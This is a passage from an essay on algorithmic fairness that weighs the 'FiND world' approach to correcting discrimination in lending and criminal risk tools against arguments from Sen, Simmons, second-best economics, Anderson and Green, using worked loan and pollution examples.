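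Sen also argues that anyone who can see that she has the power to reduce an injustice has a reason to do so, whether or not she caused it. He takes the idea from the Buddha, who argued that a mother has duties to her child because of what she can do for the child, not because she gave birth to it. Clara's bank didn't underpay her, but it can help her, so it has some reason to. By the same argument, the state has a heavier duty, because it has far more power over wages.

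### Why a remedy may need a goal

The philosopher John Simmons defended Rawls's order in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He accepts Sen's point that we can compare two mountains without knowing about Everest, but argues that a climber who wants to reach the highest peak needs to know where it is, because the higher of two lesser peaks may be a dead end. For example, a payment to mothers who stay at home would raise many women's incomes this year, but it might also keep them out of the jobs through which women could eventually earn as much as men. We can't tell whether such a policy is progress without some idea of the long-term goal.

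*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, also argues that work on actual injustice requires a theory of perfect justice. It mentions the problem of reforms that would make a society more just in the long run but require one generation to sacrifice for the next.

Steinhoff (2015), in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*, argues that the recent defenses of Rawls, including Simmons's, fail, although he thinks other kinds of ideal theory are useful. Simmons's argument does show that reformers need goals, but these can be modest. Someone who wants women to get equal pay for equal work can judge the payment to mothers without a full description of a just society.

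The FiND world is a poor candidate for the goal anyway. Rawls wanted an ideal that people could bring about, but the town had 25 leading positions and its warped version had 40. No reform could lead there without creating more leading positions.

### One ideal condition at a time

Another difficulty comes from economics. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for reaching its best possible state, it is no longer generally desirable to meet the others.

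Suppose a single factory makes a chemical at a cost of 3 per tonne. The first tonne is worth 10 to its buyer, and each further tonne is worth 1 less. The factory earns the most by charging 7, so it sells 4 tonnes. If competitors enter the market and drive the price down to 3, buyers take 8 tonnes. The table shows the value to buyers minus the cost of production and of any harm from pollution.

| | No pollution | Pollution does harm of 4 per tonne |
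|---|---|---|
| One factory, 4 tonnes | 22 | 6 |
| Competition, 8 tonnes | 28 | −4 |

An ideal market has both free competition and clean production. If production is clean, replacing the monopoly with competition makes people better off. But if production pollutes and nobody can stop the pollution, competition leaves people worse off than the monopoly did, because it doubles the polluting output.

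*A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* discusses the political counterpart, the "bad effects criticism" that principles designed for an ideal society may do harm when people follow them in a real one. The FiND world is open to this criticism because it removes the effects of some attributes and leaves other inequalities in place. Suppose a bank has money for 50 loans and receives 100 applications, 25 from each group in the next table. Being a woman lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points and growing up poor lowers it by 10, but only sex is a protected attribute, with men as the baseline.

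| Applicants | Real chance | FiND chance | Loans by real chance | Loans by FiND chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men from wealthy families | 80% | 80% | 25 | 25 |
| Men from poor families | 70% | 70% | 25 | 0 |
| Women from wealthy families | 60% | 80% | 0 | 25 |
| Women from poor families | 50% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

Using FiND chances eliminates the gap between men and women. But the share of loans going to people from poor families falls from half to zero. The poorest women, who were worst off to begin with, gain nothing. Anyone who cares most about poverty will think the correction has made matters worse.

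The example also illustrates Sen's argument that we can't rank societies by their distance from an ideal. A society can fall short in several respects, and knowing the ideal isn't enough to weigh those shortfalls against each other. In a world where neither sex nor family wealth mattered, all 100 applicants would have an 80% chance, and the bank would have to draw lots. Each way of lending departs from that world in one respect and matches it in the other. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly take the impossibility theorem to show that a single decision-maker in an unjust society can't close every gap at once, and that closing one may widen another.

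Treating family wealth as a protected attribute too would solve the problem here, but it is hard to know where to stop. Rawls thought that people don't deserve their natural talents any more than their parents' money. If society protected every attribute people don't deserve, lenders might have almost nothing left on which to base their decisions.

### A measure of what a person is owed

Most of these objections assume that the FiND world is a goal for society. Its defenders can reply that it is only a way to measure what a person is owed. When a careless driver injures a pianist, a court bases her compensation on what she would have earned without the accident, and we don't expect the court to make the roads safer as well. In the same way, Clara's 75% could measure what she is owed by anyone who assesses her as a borrower, while reforming wages and schools is a task for other people.

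This reading fits the text well, since Bothmann and colleagues present the fictitious world as a basis for deciding how to treat individuals. But the driver who injured the pianist is the one who pays her, whereas Clara's bank has done her no wrong. The court also awards the pianist money rather than ordering an orchestra to hire her as if she could still play. If employers have cost Clara 10,000 euros a year, the comparison supports a claim to that money at least as well as a claim to a loan.

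Bothmann and colleagues also say that their approach gradually reduces inequality. This may be true of jobs, where a woman hired on her FiND merit can gain the experience she was denied. It is less likely for loans that borrowers can't repay. In either case, Clara's employer keeps underpaying her, so every bank, landlord and insurer she deals with has to make its own correction.

Even as a measure of what people are owed, the fair world takes the target of each decision as given. Suppose a law firm promotes people based on how many evening hours they work. In the FiND world, a mother gets credit for the hours she would have worked if sex had made no difference, but nobody asks whether evening hours should count. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the related point that treating similar people similarly can reproduce past privilege if the measure of similarity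 reflects it. Bothmann and colleagues leave the definition of merit to society, but in practice the firm usually chooses it.

### Neutrality or preference?

Some people think justice requires more than neutrality. Anderson distinguishes four arguments for affirmative action: it compensates people for past wrongs, blocks present discrimination, increases diversity, and helps integrate a segregated society. A neutral correction can block discrimination if the bank estimates the effects correctly. The other three arguments can justify going further.

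If Clara has earned 10,000 euros less each year for ten years, she has lost 100,000 euros, and judging her fairly from now on doesn't give them back. Someone who sees justice as compensation for past losses could want to treat her better than Jonas, at least for a while. But a loan is a poor way to compensate people, because it helps only those who apply, and they have to pay the money back.

Anderson favours the argument from integration. People often find jobs and get advice through people they know, so segregation keeps a group at a disadvantage even after open discrimination ends. A firm that hires its first Black managers may improve the prospects of people who never applied to it. FiND merit leaves out this benefit because it concerns only the applicant's own chance of doing well. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly complains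 that fairness research in general treats people as isolated, although in networks and rankings one person's opportunities depend on how others are connected and compared.

A defender of neutrality can include some of these benefits in the definition of merit. A medical school might count an applicant's willingness to work in a district with few doctors, whatever the applicant's race. Neutrality also has a natural stopping point. A bank can tell Emil that it credits Clara with the 15 points she lost because of her sex, but it would struggle to say how many points integration is worth. Preference may still be justified within legal limits, but it places a burden on people like Emil for the sake of others, and they can reasonably ask why it should fall on them.

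### Changing what surrounds the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) wants reformers to look beyond the decision itself. He draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who rejects Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. She asks instead whether an inequality belongs to a social hierarchy, such as the dominance of men over women. This challenges the basis of the FiND world, because Bothmann and colleagues build on Aristotle's rule.

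Green's main example is a risk tool that predicts perfectly who will reoffend. It would satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, but it would also lead courts to detain a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has left them at higher risk. Green thinks this difference in risk is real, not just a product of biased policing. Using the tool would punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

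Bothmann and colleagues can agree with much of this, because they don't let a court rely on real risk if race has influenced it. They and Green part ways over what to do next. Instead of imagining equal base rates, Green wants to make the real ones more equal, or to make less depend on the decision:

- The "relational response" reduces the inequality that people bring to the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing lowers crime, and legislators can repeal laws that criminalised behaviour in order to subjugate minorities.
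- The "structural response" reduces the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision. Courts can offer high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

For Clara, the relational response might be to enforce equal pay, and the structural response might be to provide affordable housing, so that being refused a mortgage matters less. Algorithms have a supporting role in Green's approach. Several American states, for example, use them to clear old criminal records faster.

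Green argues that this avoids what the legal scholar Martha Minow calls the "dilemma of difference". Treating everyone the same can preserve the effects of past wrongs, while special treatment can stigmatise the people it is meant to help. If women earned as much as men, a bank would not have to choose between ignoring Clara's sex and correcting for it.

But equal pay may take decades, and the bank has to answer Clara this week. Green accepts ordinary fairness methods where neither the inequality nor the decision reinforces a social hierarchy, but hard cases are rarely like that. In those cases, his advice is clearer for legislators than for a judge with a defendant in front of her. The FiND world at least gives that judge a standard. Green worries that a better tool makes detention itself look legitimate and so delays reform, and a court that used FiND chances would have to take that risk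 seriously.

The causal estimates used to build a warped world could also help with the reforms that Green and Anderson want. If a city learned from privilege scores that most of women's disadvantage in borrowing came through their pay, it would have good reason to investigate employers before asking banks to change their formulas.
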